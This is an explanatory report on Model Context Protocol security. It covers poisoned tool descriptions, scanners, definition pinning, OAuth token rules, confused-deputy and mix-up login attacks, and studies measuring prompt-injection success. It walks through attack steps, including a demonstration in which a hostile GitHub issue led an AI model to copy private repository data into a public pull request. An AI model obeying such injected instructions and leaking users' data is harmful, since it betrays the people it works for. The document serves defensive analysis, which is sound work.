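The simplest defence is to let the user read what the model reads, but current hosts do this poorly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven hosts and found that five did not check tool definitions for hostile text. Some hosts, such as Cline, show tool descriptions on a settings page during installation, but not when the model makes a call. Claude Desktop and Cline show every argument of a call before it runs, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long one. This kept the chats in the WhatsApp demonstration out of sight.

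Hosts could fix several of these faults with little work by wrapping long lines, making invisible characters visible, and highlighting any address or phone number that did not come from the user.

Asking people to read every description is less realistic. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, about a dozen per server. At that rate, the travel assistant's three connectors might have nearly 40. An administrator can reasonably read 40 descriptions once, but few employees would keep rereading them.

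The study of seven hosts concludes that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. But it used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every host except Gemini CLI, so its results can show that hosts differ but not whether changing the host matters more than changing the model. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both, and nine of their twelve set-ups had nearly the same overall success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. However, they tested frameworks, and a finished application can add checks and confirmation boxes that a framework leaves out.

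### Scanners

Scanners can check thousands of tool descriptions automatically. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists several, including MCP-Scan and MCP-Shield, which look for hidden instructions in tool definitions and configuration files. It also lists Cisco's MCP Scanner, which combines fixed rules with an analysis of meaning.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test how well fixed rules detect attacks. It looked for commands combined with tool names or web addresses, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of the 45 attack scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine were helpful notes that named another tool on the same server, such as "use the other tool for text files". The attacks it missed included instructions in other languages, instructions written as company policy, and hostile text in tool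 results.

A false-alarm rate of 7.2% sounds tolerable, but poisoned descriptions are rare. Suppose that one description in 1,000 is poisoned and that the scanner catches 44.4% of those. On average it would then produce:

999 × 7.2% ≈ 72 false alarms

1 × 44.4% ≈ 0.44 correct alarms

That is about 160 false alarms for each correct one. A registry with a paid review team might tolerate this, but someone installing a single connector would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

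*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 1,907 agent sessions, using only its fixed rules. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones. The test was hard on the scanner because some of the tampering was in the servers' code, which a program that reads descriptions cannot detect. Zha and colleagues ran mcp-scanner on 100 servers in a configuration that compared each tool's code with its description, and it made two reports, both incorrect.

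The best detection rate comes from *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), whose program mcp-sec-audit flagged 367 of 491 MCPTox samples, or 74.7%. But one of the program's most frequent findings was that a tool could write files, which is true of many legitimate tools, including the expenses connector. A detection rate on poisoned samples does not measure how many good connectors the program would reject.

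Shaikh and Montaruli also cite MindGuard, which examines how a model's attention moves between parts of its context and reaches 94% to 99% precision. MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial AI service don't have.

A scan is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and catches careless attackers, but a clean result is weak evidence that a description is safe.

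### Signed definitions

Signing a tool definition, like signing an Agent Card, can reveal whether anyone has altered it. In 2025 Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which combines signed tool definitions with OAuth. The supplier signs each version of a definition, and the client verifies the signature before it passes the text to the model. A changed definition needs a new version, which the user must approve.

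This would have prevented the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration from happening silently, as long as the host enforced the new approval. It would also stop an intruder who could alter a supplier's tool list but lacked the signing key.

ETDI would not stop a dishonest supplier. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the one that stole emails, and each signature would have been valid. ETDI also depends on suppliers adopting it, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks they examined deliberately checked tool definitions, let alone their signatures.

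### Pinning a definition

Pinning needs no cooperation from the supplier. The host records the approved tool definition and refuses anything different. To make the comparison easy, it stores a hash, a short value calculated from the text by a fixed procedure, so the same text always gives the same hash.

Suppose the administrator approves this description of the flight-search tool:

*Finds flights between two airports. Returns fares in euros.*

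A toy recipe is enough to show the idea. Multiply the number of letters in each word by the word's position in the text, and add up the results:

5×1 + 7×2 + 7×3 + 3×4 + 8×5 + 7×6 + 5×7 + 2×8 + 5×9 = 230

The host stores 230. A week later, the server supplies a description with a different second sentence:

*Finds flights between two airports. Needs the traveller's passport number.*

5×1 + 7×2 + 7×3 + 3×4 + 8×5 + 5×6 + 3×7 + 10×8 + 8×9 + 6×10 = 355

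The values differ, so the host withholds the new text from the model and shows the administrator what has changed.

An attacker could easily fool this recipe. Changing "euros" to "pesos" leaves the total at 230, because both words have five letters. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character value. Changing a single letter gives a completely different value, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to construct two texts with the same value.

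Several details determine whether pinning works in practice:

- **The hash must cover everything the model reads.** That includes the schema and annotations as well as the description. The host should arrange the fields in a standard order first, or a harmless reshuffle will set off an alarm.
- **The host must pin the whole list of tools.** A poisoned tool can do harm without being called, so a new tool is as serious as a changed one.
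- **The check must happen every time the server supplies definitions.** The Deadbugz server passed any check that ended before the third call. It also put its instructions in prompt templates, ready-made prompts that an MCP server can offer, so the host should pin those too.
- **Somebody must have read the first version.** If the original description is poisoned, pinning preserves the poison.

The main drawback is interruptions. Harmless edits to descriptions are common, as Kraishan's figures on silent drift showed, and each one would stop the connector until somebody approved it. Showing only the changed sentence would make most approvals quick. A company could also keep using the old definition while an administrator reviews the new one, though this may fail if the tool now requires different arguments.

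### A harmful change behind the same description

Pinning the definition would not have caught postmark-mcp. Snyk found only one notable difference between version 1.0.15 and the malicious version 1.0.18, in the function that sends the email. The tool's name and arguments stayed the same, so a hash of its definition would not have changed. The malicious code also reported its version to clients as 1.0.0. In the same article, Snyk recommends its own scanner, mcp-scan, but acknowledges that the attack was a backdoor in the code and did not involve poisoned text.

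For a connector that runs on the company's own machine, the remedy is to pin the code as well, by recording the exact version and a hash of the whole package and turning off automatic updates. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have stayed on it, and a reviewer comparing that version with the next would have had very little new code to read. Pinning also means the company has to install security fixes by hand, which it may forget to do.

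A remote connector's operator can still change the code without changing the tool list, for example to start selling the employee's travel plans. Test searches with known answers might reveal a few changes, such as inflated fares. They would not reveal what the operator does with the queries, and a server that can count a client's calls could also return normal results to clients that look like testers.

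### Who should check

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about missing checks to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of an official MCP development kit said that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library passes on whatever the server supplies and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft noted that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects its customers to vet connectors as they would any other outside service, but agreed to clarify its documentation.

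Each answer is defensible. Developers of a general-purpose library cannot know which connectors a company trusts or which changes it would welcome. Microsoft is right that a company connected to a hostile server has already made a serious mistake. But people make that mistake without knowing it, as the users of postmark-mcp did. Reviewing tool calls is also a weak safeguard, because a call that sends out a stolen chat history can appear to contain only the word "Hi".

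A library can compare two hashes of a tool's definition without using the company's policy. It could report that the definition has changed and leave the decision to the application. That would be a small addition, and every application built on the library could use it.

The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block the scenarios in which the malicious server copied a genuine tool's name. Its overall attack rate was 16.6%, well below the average. Another framework, AG2, had a rate of 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli advise against choosing AG2 for its low rate, because the models still generated the harmful calls.

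### Approving the flight-search connector

The travel company should prefer the local version of the flight-search connector, since it can pin both the definition and the code. An administrator can examine it in a container that holds no company data:

1. Read every description, schema and prompt template in full, with invisible characters displayed. A flight search has no good reason to mention email, the expenses file, or things the user should not be told.
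2. Run a scanner, and treat an alarm as a reason to look again.
3. Make several dozen ordinary searches, restart the connector, and request the tool list again. This would have exposed both the Deadbugz server and the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, although a more patient attacker could wait longer.
4. Record the hashes of the complete tool list and of the package, and set the assistant to refuse anything else.

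The company also has to choose a model, and on the evidence from July 2026, that choice may matter more than the rest of the list. The same attacks succeeded about half the time against one model and almost never against another. The company should repeat such a test whenever its supplier replaces the model, because Mistral's newer model did worse than its old one.

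## Giving a connector access to accounts

The flight-search connector needs two cities and a date, but the mailbox connector has to act in the employee's name. The company cannot inspect the mailbox connector's code, because it runs on the operator's machines, but the company can limit what the operator can do with the account.

An email password would set no such limit. It opens the whole account and works until someone changes it, and the mail provider can't tell the connector from the employee. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that lets its holder use an account or service within stated limits. These usually include an expiry time and a list of permissions, called scopes, which might include "read mail" but not "send mail". Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires.

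### How the employee logs in

OAuth separates the connector from the login service (formally, the "authorization server"), which checks the user's identity and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the exchange, which works as follows for the mailbox.

1. The client sends the connector a request without a token. The connector refuses it and points the client to a document that names its login service.
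2. The client fetches the login service's description of itself and records its issuer, a web address that serves as the service's official name.
3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the login page in the employee's browser. It sends along its own client ID, a scrambled form of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the connector.
4. The employee logs in, reads the list of permissions and approves it.
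5. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
6. The client sends the code and the original secret to the login service and receives an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the connector.

The one-time secret is part of a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who copies the code on its way through the browser cannot exchange it without the secret.

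The first two steps carry their own risk because the client fetches addresses that the connector supplies. If the assistant runs on a company server, a malicious connector could direct the client to an address inside the company's network, where some cloud platforms keep the server's credentials. The Model Context Protocol's security guide recommends that such clients block private addresses, apply the same check to redirects, and send these requests through a filtering proxy.

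### The rules through five versions

| Version | Change to the login rules | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None existed | |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Remote connectors had no common way to log users in |
| June 2025 | The client states which server each token is for | A malicious server could obtain a token and use it elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves by a web address, and request permissions in stages | Any program could register under any name, and clients had reason to ask for everything at once |
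| July 2026 | The client checks which login service sent a code, and keeps separate credentials for each service | A client could send a code or credential to the wrong login service |

The official changelogs for March 2025, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 confirm the order of the changes in the table. Of these changes, only the June 2025 one is listed with its purpose, so the other entries in the last column are based on the project's guidance and on what each rule prevents.

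The November 2025 change concerns how an assistant identifies itself to a new connector whose login service has no record of it. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, the client sent its name and return address and immediately received a client ID, but the login service had nothing to check the name against. Under the newer method, the client ID is a web address. The login service fetches a document from that address listing the client's name and permitted return addresses, so an impostor would normally need control of the client's domain.

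Programs on a laptop are an exception because their return address is on the laptop itself, where any other program can listen for the code. An attacker's program could therefore present the real assistant's client ID, and the employee would see the genuine name. The July 2026 revision deprecated the older method, which still works.

Login itself has remained optional in every version, and many remote servers still have none.

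### A token for the wrong service

The mailbox connector fetches email from the company's mail provider and does not store any of it. Two connections therefore need protection, one from the assistant to the connector and one from the connector to the provider.

A developer could save work by using one token for both the connector and the mail provider. In this shortcut, called token passthrough, the assistant would obtain a token meant for the provider, and the connector would forward it. The email would still arrive, but the provider could no longer tell which program was making the requests. Its limits on each program would stop working, and its logs would mislead anyone investigating a theft. Someone with a stolen token could also use the connector as a relay.

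MCP forbids this with two rules. The connector must accept only tokens issued for it, and it must obtain a separate token for the mail provider. The June 2025 change makes the first rule workable. The client names the connector when it asks for a token, the login service writes that name into the token as its "audience", and the connector rejects tokens with any other audience. If the flight-search operator tries its own token on the mailbox connector, the connector rejects it because the audience is wrong.

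The client has to name the connector even if the login service ignores the name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that this way of binding tokens works only when the login service supports it. The connector also has to check the binding, and from the assistant's side, only testing can show whether it does.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using it for someone else. Here the deputy is the mailbox connector, which uses one fixed client ID with the mail provider no matter which assistant is connected. The security guide describes an attack that would go like this:

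1. The employee connects the travel assistant and approves the connector on the mail provider's page. The provider stores a cookie in the browser so that it need not ask again.
2. The attacker registers a program with the connector and gives a return address on the attacker's own site.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for that program.
4. The employee clicks. The provider finds the cookie, recognises the connector's client ID, skips the approval page and sends a code to the connector.
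5. The connector finishes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and reads the employee's email through the connector.

PKCE does not help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The audience check passes, because the token is for the mailbox connector.

To prevent this attack, the connector must show its own approval page before it sends anyone to the mail provider. The page must name the program requesting access, list the permissions and show the return address. The connector must also store approvals separately for each user and program. After clicking the link, the employee would then see a request from an unfamiliar program. The attack also fails if the mail provider asks for approval every time, but the connector's developer cannot count on that.

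### A login code sent to the wrong place

The travel assistant has several connectors, and each can specify a different login service. Suppose the company chose the remote version of the flight-search connector, and the connector's malicious operator also runs a login service.

1. The employee starts to connect the flight search. The client records the operator's login service as the issuer and opens its page.
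2. That page redirects the browser to the mailbox connector's login service. It reuses the assistant's client ID and scrambled secret but asks for access to the mailbox.
3. The mailbox's login service may show its usual page, or nothing if the employee has approved the assistant before. It sends a code back to the assistant.
4. The client is still waiting for a code from the flight-search login service, so it sends this one there, together with the secret.
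5. The operator exchanges the code and secret at the mailbox's login service and receives a token for the employee's mailbox.

This is a mix-up attack. A pre-release draft of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that the earlier defences fail because PKCE offers no protection once the client gives the attacker the secret, and naming the intended server offers none if the attacker can rewrite the request in transit.

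The July 2026 revision adds a check between steps 3 and 4. The mailbox's login service includes its issuer identifier with the code, and the client compares that identifier, character by character, with the one it recorded in step 1. The two differ, so the client stops without sending the code.

OAuth's other standard protection against mix-ups is to use a different return address for each login service. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, explains that this is incompatible with the client IDs introduced in November 2025 to improve registration, because the document behind a client ID is fixed and cannot list every login service.

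The new check has a gap because login services "SHOULD" send their issuer but do not have to. If a service neither sends it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The draft included a warning that the check offers no protection in that case, but the final text omits the warning. The maintainers expect a later version to make the issuer mandatory. They also consider mix-ups more common in MCP than elsewhere, because one client deals with many servers, though they cite no actual theft.

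Under a related rule, when a connector changes its login service, the client must register again and must not reuse its old credentials with the new service. Otherwise, the connector's operator could collect those credentials by naming a login service they control.

### The end of sessions

The July 2026 revision also changed how connectors keep track of their work between requests. Previously, a remote server could give each client a session ID, which the client repeated with every request. The rules forbade servers from treating this ID as proof of identity, but if a server did so anyway, someone who stole the ID could impersonate the client. On services spread over several machines, the thief could also use a shared queue to insert a message into the victim's session, and the victim's model would read it.

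The maintainers removed sessions from the new version mainly so that any machine in a service could answer any request. Previously, a service with many machines had to send each client back to the same one or keep a shared record of sessions. Removing sessions also improves security, but only once both sides have upgraded, and many programs will support the older versions for some time.

Servers can also no longer contact users unprompted. They can ask for input only in reply to a call, using the method in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). Suppose the mailbox connector needs confirmation before it deletes three old emails. It can send its question with a block of text called `requestState`, which records its progress, and the client returns the block when it repeats the call with the employee's answer.

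The block passes through the client, which could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which the client changes "step 1" to "step 2" and substitutes a different file, so the server skips the confirmation and deletes the wrong file. A client that already has permission to delete the employee's mail gains little from this. The danger is much greater if the block identifies which mailbox to use, because the client could then substitute a colleague's.

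The specification requires servers to protect the block whenever it affects permissions, data or the program's decisions. The server calculates a short code from the block and a secret key, and a client without the key can't produce a matching code for an altered block. Someone could still reuse a genuine block, so Körbächer recommends that the server also tie it to the user and the original request, give it an expiry time, and keep a record of used blocks for actions that must happen only once.

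### Akamai's warnings

Two months before the final release, the maintainers published a near-final version. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, welcomed the removal of sessions but warned that the revision shifts much of the security work from the protocol to connector developers. They work for Akamai, which sells protection for MCP, and they describe possible attacks but report no actual ones. They also credit the revision with moving to strict OAuth 2.1, though the rules had been based on OAuth 2.1 since March 2025.

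Their first warning is that the specification tells developers to verify the block of state without prescribing a method, so each developer has to build one. The official Python development kit now largely addresses this problem. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the kit includes a component that seals each outgoing block and verifies it on return.

Sealing the block does not protect handles, the identifiers a server gives the model to repeat in later calls, such as the number of a draft email. The maintainers prefer handles to hidden sessions because the model can see them and pass them between tools. That visibility also exposes them to prompt injection. Backslash Security warns that a hostile tool result could contain an instruction to use a handle the attacker chose. The connector therefore has to check that the draft belongs to the logged-in user, not just that it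 exists.

Clients can also attach unsigned metadata to any request. If a server trusted a line such as "tenant: admin", any client could give itself admin access.

Another warning concerns web requests whose headers and body disagree. Headers are short labelled lines that network equipment can read easily, and the body contains the message. Clients must now copy the name of the tool from the body into a header. An attacker could put "search" in the header and "delete" in the body, so that a checkpoint approves a search and the connector performs a deletion. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that reads the body to reject a request if the two disagree. Older versions of the protocol have no such rule, so the specification advises checkpoints that rely on these headers to refuse requests that use those versions.

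A server's author can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers, where any machine along the route may record them. The proposal that introduced the feature advises against doing this with passwords, keys or personal details, but a careless author still could.

With an extension called MCP Apps, the mailbox connector can display its own panel with buttons and forms inside the assistant. If the panel shows an incoming email without first disabling any code in it, a stranger's code could run there and display a false login form, a familiar problem on the web. According to the announcement of the Model Context Protocol's near-final version, the host isolates the panel from the rest of the assistant, can review its template beforehand, and sends any action from it through the same approval steps as a tool call. These protections would not stop an employee from typing a password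 into a convincing form.

The last warning is mainly for operators. A client can start a resource-intensive background task with one small request and then disconnect, so servers need to limit how much work each user can start.

### Checks in each server or at a shared gateway

A company with three connectors can ask each operator to check permissions properly, but one with three hundred will probably want a gateway, which sits between agents and connectors and applies one policy to all calls. A gateway can block a tool for everyone within minutes, keep a single log, and enforce limits across connectors. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of limiting each customer to ten database calls a minute, which the new headers make much easier to enforce.

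The maintainers have been inconsistent about how far a gateway can rely on those headers. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". The project's accepted proposal for the headers forbids treating their values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. The proposal is safer to follow. A gateway can use the header to route traffic or reject an obviously forbidden call, but it should read the body and check the user's permissions before allowing a sensitive call.

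Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* notes that the headers do not show who is calling or whether the call should go ahead. Tigera has a product to promote, but it is right about the headers. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* argues that OAuth scopes leave a similar gap. A "send mail" scope lets the assistant email anyone. If the company wants attachments to go only to its own staff and the hotels it has booked, it needs a rule that checks each message.

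A gateway cannot replace the checks in each server. Anyone who bypasses the gateway reaches the connector directly, and a connector on the employee's laptop may never send its traffic through the gateway at all. A gateway may also hold tokens for every connected account, which makes it an attractive target. If it uses one fixed client ID with each outside service, it is open to the same confused-deputy attack as the mailbox connector, and its developers have to prevent that too.

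A large company would sensibly use both a gateway and checks in each connector. The gateway can enforce company-wide rules, while each connector still has to refuse tokens meant for another service and requests for another person's data. The small travel company could start with the assistant's own settings and avoid running another sensitive system.

Larger companies can also manage logins centrally. With MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable, an administrator grants access through the company's existing login system, and employees' connectors are ready when they first sign in. Employees skip a series of approval pages they might not read, but a setting that grants too much access then applies to all of them.

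### Long-lived keys and short-lived tokens

Many connectors still use a fixed key, which the user creates once and pastes into a settings file. This is simple and suits programs that run without anyone present to log in. Under the specification, local connectors should take their credentials from the settings they start with instead of following the OAuth procedure.

If the company replaces its keys once a year, a thief may be able to use a leaked key for up to a year. A token that expires after an hour limits the thief to an hour at most.

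That comparison is a little too favourable to tokens, because the client often also has a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without another login. A thief who copies the refresh token gets access for much more than an hour. For clients that can't keep a secret of their own, such as programs on a laptop, the login service must therefore issue a new refresh token each time the client uses the old one. If the thief and the real client both try the same refresh token, the service can detect the theft.

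Short-lived tokens don't protect against prompt injection. If instructions in a hostile email cause the model to forward a contract, the assistant will do so within seconds, using a valid token. Narrow permissions help, because a token that can only read mail can't be used to send the contract. Similarly, if an agent needs only one GitHub project, limiting its token to that project prevents an injected prompt from using the token to reach the others.

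MCP's rules for choosing scopes favour narrow tokens but do not guarantee them. The connector should specify which scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for those. If the connector doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the connector's published list. Under the specification, that list should contain only basic scopes, but a careless developer can put every scope on it.

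Permissions also tend to accumulate. When a task needs a new scope, the client requests it along with every scope it requested before, so that earlier features keep working. An assistant that read mail on Monday and sent one message on Tuesday may keep both permissions for months. The company can prevent this by occasionally revoking access and letting the assistant ask again.

### Passing authority on

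When the assistant gives part of a job to another program, that program should receive no more authority than its part requires. With the symbol ⊆ meaning "no more than", the rule is:

visa agent's permissions ⊆ assistant's permissions ⊆ employee's permissions

The visa agent needs a passport scan and the travel dates. If the assistant gave the agent its mailbox token to find them, the visa firm could read all the mail the assistant can read. The assistant should send the two items and no token.

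The mailbox connector does need its own permissions, because it has to log in to the mail provider. MCP requires a separate token for that login but does not require the token to be as limited as the assistant's. The assistant might be allowed only to read mail, while the connector is allowed to read, send and delete it. The employee sees these permissions on two different pages and should read both, because the connector's permissions, shown on the second page, determine what the operator could do.

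Several standards let one program pass reduced authority to another. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, lets a program exchange its token for a new one with a different audience and fewer permissions. The new token can name both the employee and the agent acting for the employee, which makes the logs clearer. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so whether it is depends on the login service's policy. Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard from 2023, can describe a permission precisely, for example a single payment up to a certain sum. Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers presented in 2014, let a holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. The holder can do this without contacting the issuer, but macaroons only work with services that accept them.

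MCP does not require any of the three. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that even after the July 2026 changes, the specification does not cover delegation, agent identity or permission for individual requests. A company can fairly easily choose a method for its own agents, but two companies have to agree on one. Until they do, sending only the necessary data is safer than sending a token.

### Connecting the mailbox

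The administrator can apply most of this in an afternoon.

1. **Create a mailbox just for travel.** Airlines and hotels can send their confirmations there. Even if the provider's narrowest permission covers a whole mailbox, the token will then expose only travel mail.
2. **Begin without permission to send.** The assistant can read confirmations and write drafts, and the employee can send them after reading them. This costs a few seconds per message and removes the easiest way to get stolen data out.
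3. **Try tokens that should fail.** With the operator's agreement, the administrator should send the connector an expired token, a token for another service, and a request with no token. A connector that accepts any of them is not safe to use.
4. **Ask about the issuer.** The login service's public description shows whether it sends its issuer with each code. If it doesn't, the assistant has no protection against a mix-up involving the mailbox.
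5. **Find out how to cancel access.** Removing the connector from the assistant may leave its tokens valid. The administrator should know where to cancel them, both at the connector's login service and at the mail provider, before there is an emergency.

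## Using several connectors together

Narrow permissions limit what a connector can do with one account, but the assistant can use all its connectors in a single job. Private data is at risk when an agent's tools together give it three abilities:

- bringing in text that an outsider can write
- reading private data
- sending data somewhere the outsider can see it

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A prompt injection can then lead the model to fetch the private data and send it out, although a reviewer who checked each tool separately would have found nothing wrong.

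### The GitHub case

The best-known example needed only one connector, GitHub's official MCP server, because it has all three abilities. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or suggestion) on a public repository, but only people the owner allows can see a private one.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration that used a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. Their owner used Claude Desktop with the model Claude 4 Opus.

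1. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository. It complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a new section about the author, using the introductory files of all the author's repositories.
2. The owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The model listed the issues and read the attacker's text.
4. It fetched files from the private repositories, which the owner's token allowed.
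5. It wrote the new section and submitted it to the public repository as a pull request (a proposed change), which anyone could read.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America. The researchers used demonstration repositories and do not report a real theft.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have refused. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking avoids the problem, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow".

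The connector's code had no bug to fix. It listed issues, read files and opened a pull request for someone with a valid token. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by changing its server, although GitHub can reduce the harm. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). That would help with a leaked token, but a salary or a plan to move abroad is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary text.

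Invariant Labs, which offers software for enforcing such rules, proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under this rule, the host would have blocked step 4, however persuasive the issue was. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. An owner who only wants help with the public project can get the same protection by using a narrower token.

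### How common the ingredients are

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from three public lists. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, three reviewers checked the results, and the team then ran the suspicious tools in Cursor to see what they could do. They confirmed that 1,062 tools had at least one of the three abilities.

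They counted 128 servers that could bring in outside text, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data out. Only two could do all three. A search for single servers that could do all three would have missed nearly all the danger, because users usually create the combination themselves by installing a web connector, a file connector and a mail connector. The true counts are probably higher, since about 30% of the servers required outside accounts that the team had trouble getting.

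The team then built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them across different servers. In each trial, the user asked Cursor to fetch content that contained hidden instructions, and Cursor ran every tool call without asking. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials resulted in a leak.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often when the tools plausibly belong to the same job. An attack chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email worked eight times out of ten, while one that combined a web page, a work plan and a music collection never worked. If they are right, an office assistant with web, file and mail tools is a particularly good target.

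They also tried the web, file and email chain with several models in five hosts, using three wordings of the attack. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. The host also mattered for some models. For example, nine of GPT-4.1's twelve leaks happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The perfect scores are encouraging, but they cover only three fixed wordings.

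### Whether MCP itself makes attacks easier

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how much of the danger comes from MCP. They gave three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) the same tools both through MCP servers and as functions that the program calls directly. They used the same attack texts in both conditions and ran 847 scenarios, most adapted from existing benchmarks.

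| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Instruction in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Instruction from one server that affects another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The overall rate doubled, but there are reasons for caution. The paper's summary gives the increase as 23–41%, although the smallest gap in these results is 16.6 percentage points. Another comparison in the paper puts the increase at 7 to 15 points. The paper also describes the specification it covers as version 1.0 from December 2024, but MCP versions are identified by date, and none is from that month.

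A bigger problem is that the paper does not explain why a model would obey the same text more often when it arrives through MCP. The two host programs in the test may have differed in how they combined text from several tools. If so, the experiment measured the design of those hosts, and a host's developer could remove much of the difference without changing the protocol.

### Where the 78.3% figure comes from

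Maloyan and Namiot varied the number of MCP servers connected to an agent while an attacker controlled exactly one of them. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Articles on MCP security often repeat the five-server figure.

The figure applies when one of five connectors is already hostile, so it doesn't measure the chance that someone with five connectors will suffer an attack. It also describes models that were old by the time the paper appeared. The rise from 47.8% to 78.3% is more useful, because it suggests that a hostile connector can do more when it has more connectors to exploit.

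The security company Pynt (2025) published another set of figures that readers can easily confuse with these. It puts the "exploitation risk" at 9% for one server, 36% for two and over 70% for five or more, and *MCP Poses Security Risks* gives 92% for ten. These figures come from an assessment of 281 servers, so they describe exposure rather than how often attackers strike. If each server carried an independent 9% risk, the risk for two would be only 17%, so most of Pynt's 36% must come from how it assesses combinations.

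### The chance of at least one bad connector

Even without dangerous combinations, each new connector is another opportunity to install a faulty one. Kraishan's corrected estimate was that 7.6% of registry servers have a high-severity problem. If that is right and the flaws are independent, the chance that ten servers chosen at random include at least one such server is:

1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.924¹⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%

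Both assumptions are doubtful. The 7.6% leaves out any flaws the scanner missed, and no company picks connectors at random from a whole registry. Assuming a rate of 4% would change the result to 34%, and assuming 15% would change it to 80%.

Flaws are also unlikely to be independent, because connectors share authors, code libraries and templates. If one developer wrote all ten connectors and made the same mistake in either all of them or none, the chance of at least one flaw would be only 7.6%, but any flaw would affect all ten. Most real collections are probably somewhere between this case and full independence.

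The calculation also leaves out the problem in the GitHub case, where the connector itself had no flaw. Ten connectors form 120 groups of three, far too many for anyone to review each time a connector changes. An administrator can instead label each tool with its abilities and have the host check the labels.

### Asking the user

When Maloyan and Namiot had the host ask the user for permission before data moved from one server to another, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 31.7%. But they assumed users would read every request carefully, and did not test any real users.

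Many people don't want to be asked for approval at all. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures showing that about 20% of new users let the agent run everything without approval, as do over 40% of experienced users. This is reasonable if the last few hundred requests were all harmless, but it is also why approval fails to stop a harmful one. People have more reason to read each request if the host asks only before data leaves the company.

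Maloyan and Namiot build approval into AttestMCP, a proposed extension to MCP that also signs messages and labels their origin. They report that it cuts cross-server attacks to 8.7%. They give the same rate for banning all movement of data between servers, even though AttestMCP asks the user by default. They don't explain why the two rates match, so the 8.7% is a poor guide to what approval alone would achieve.

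### Filters and trained models

An injection filter is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, including filters, against attackers who adapted to them. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system and used the result to write a better one. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences by hand.

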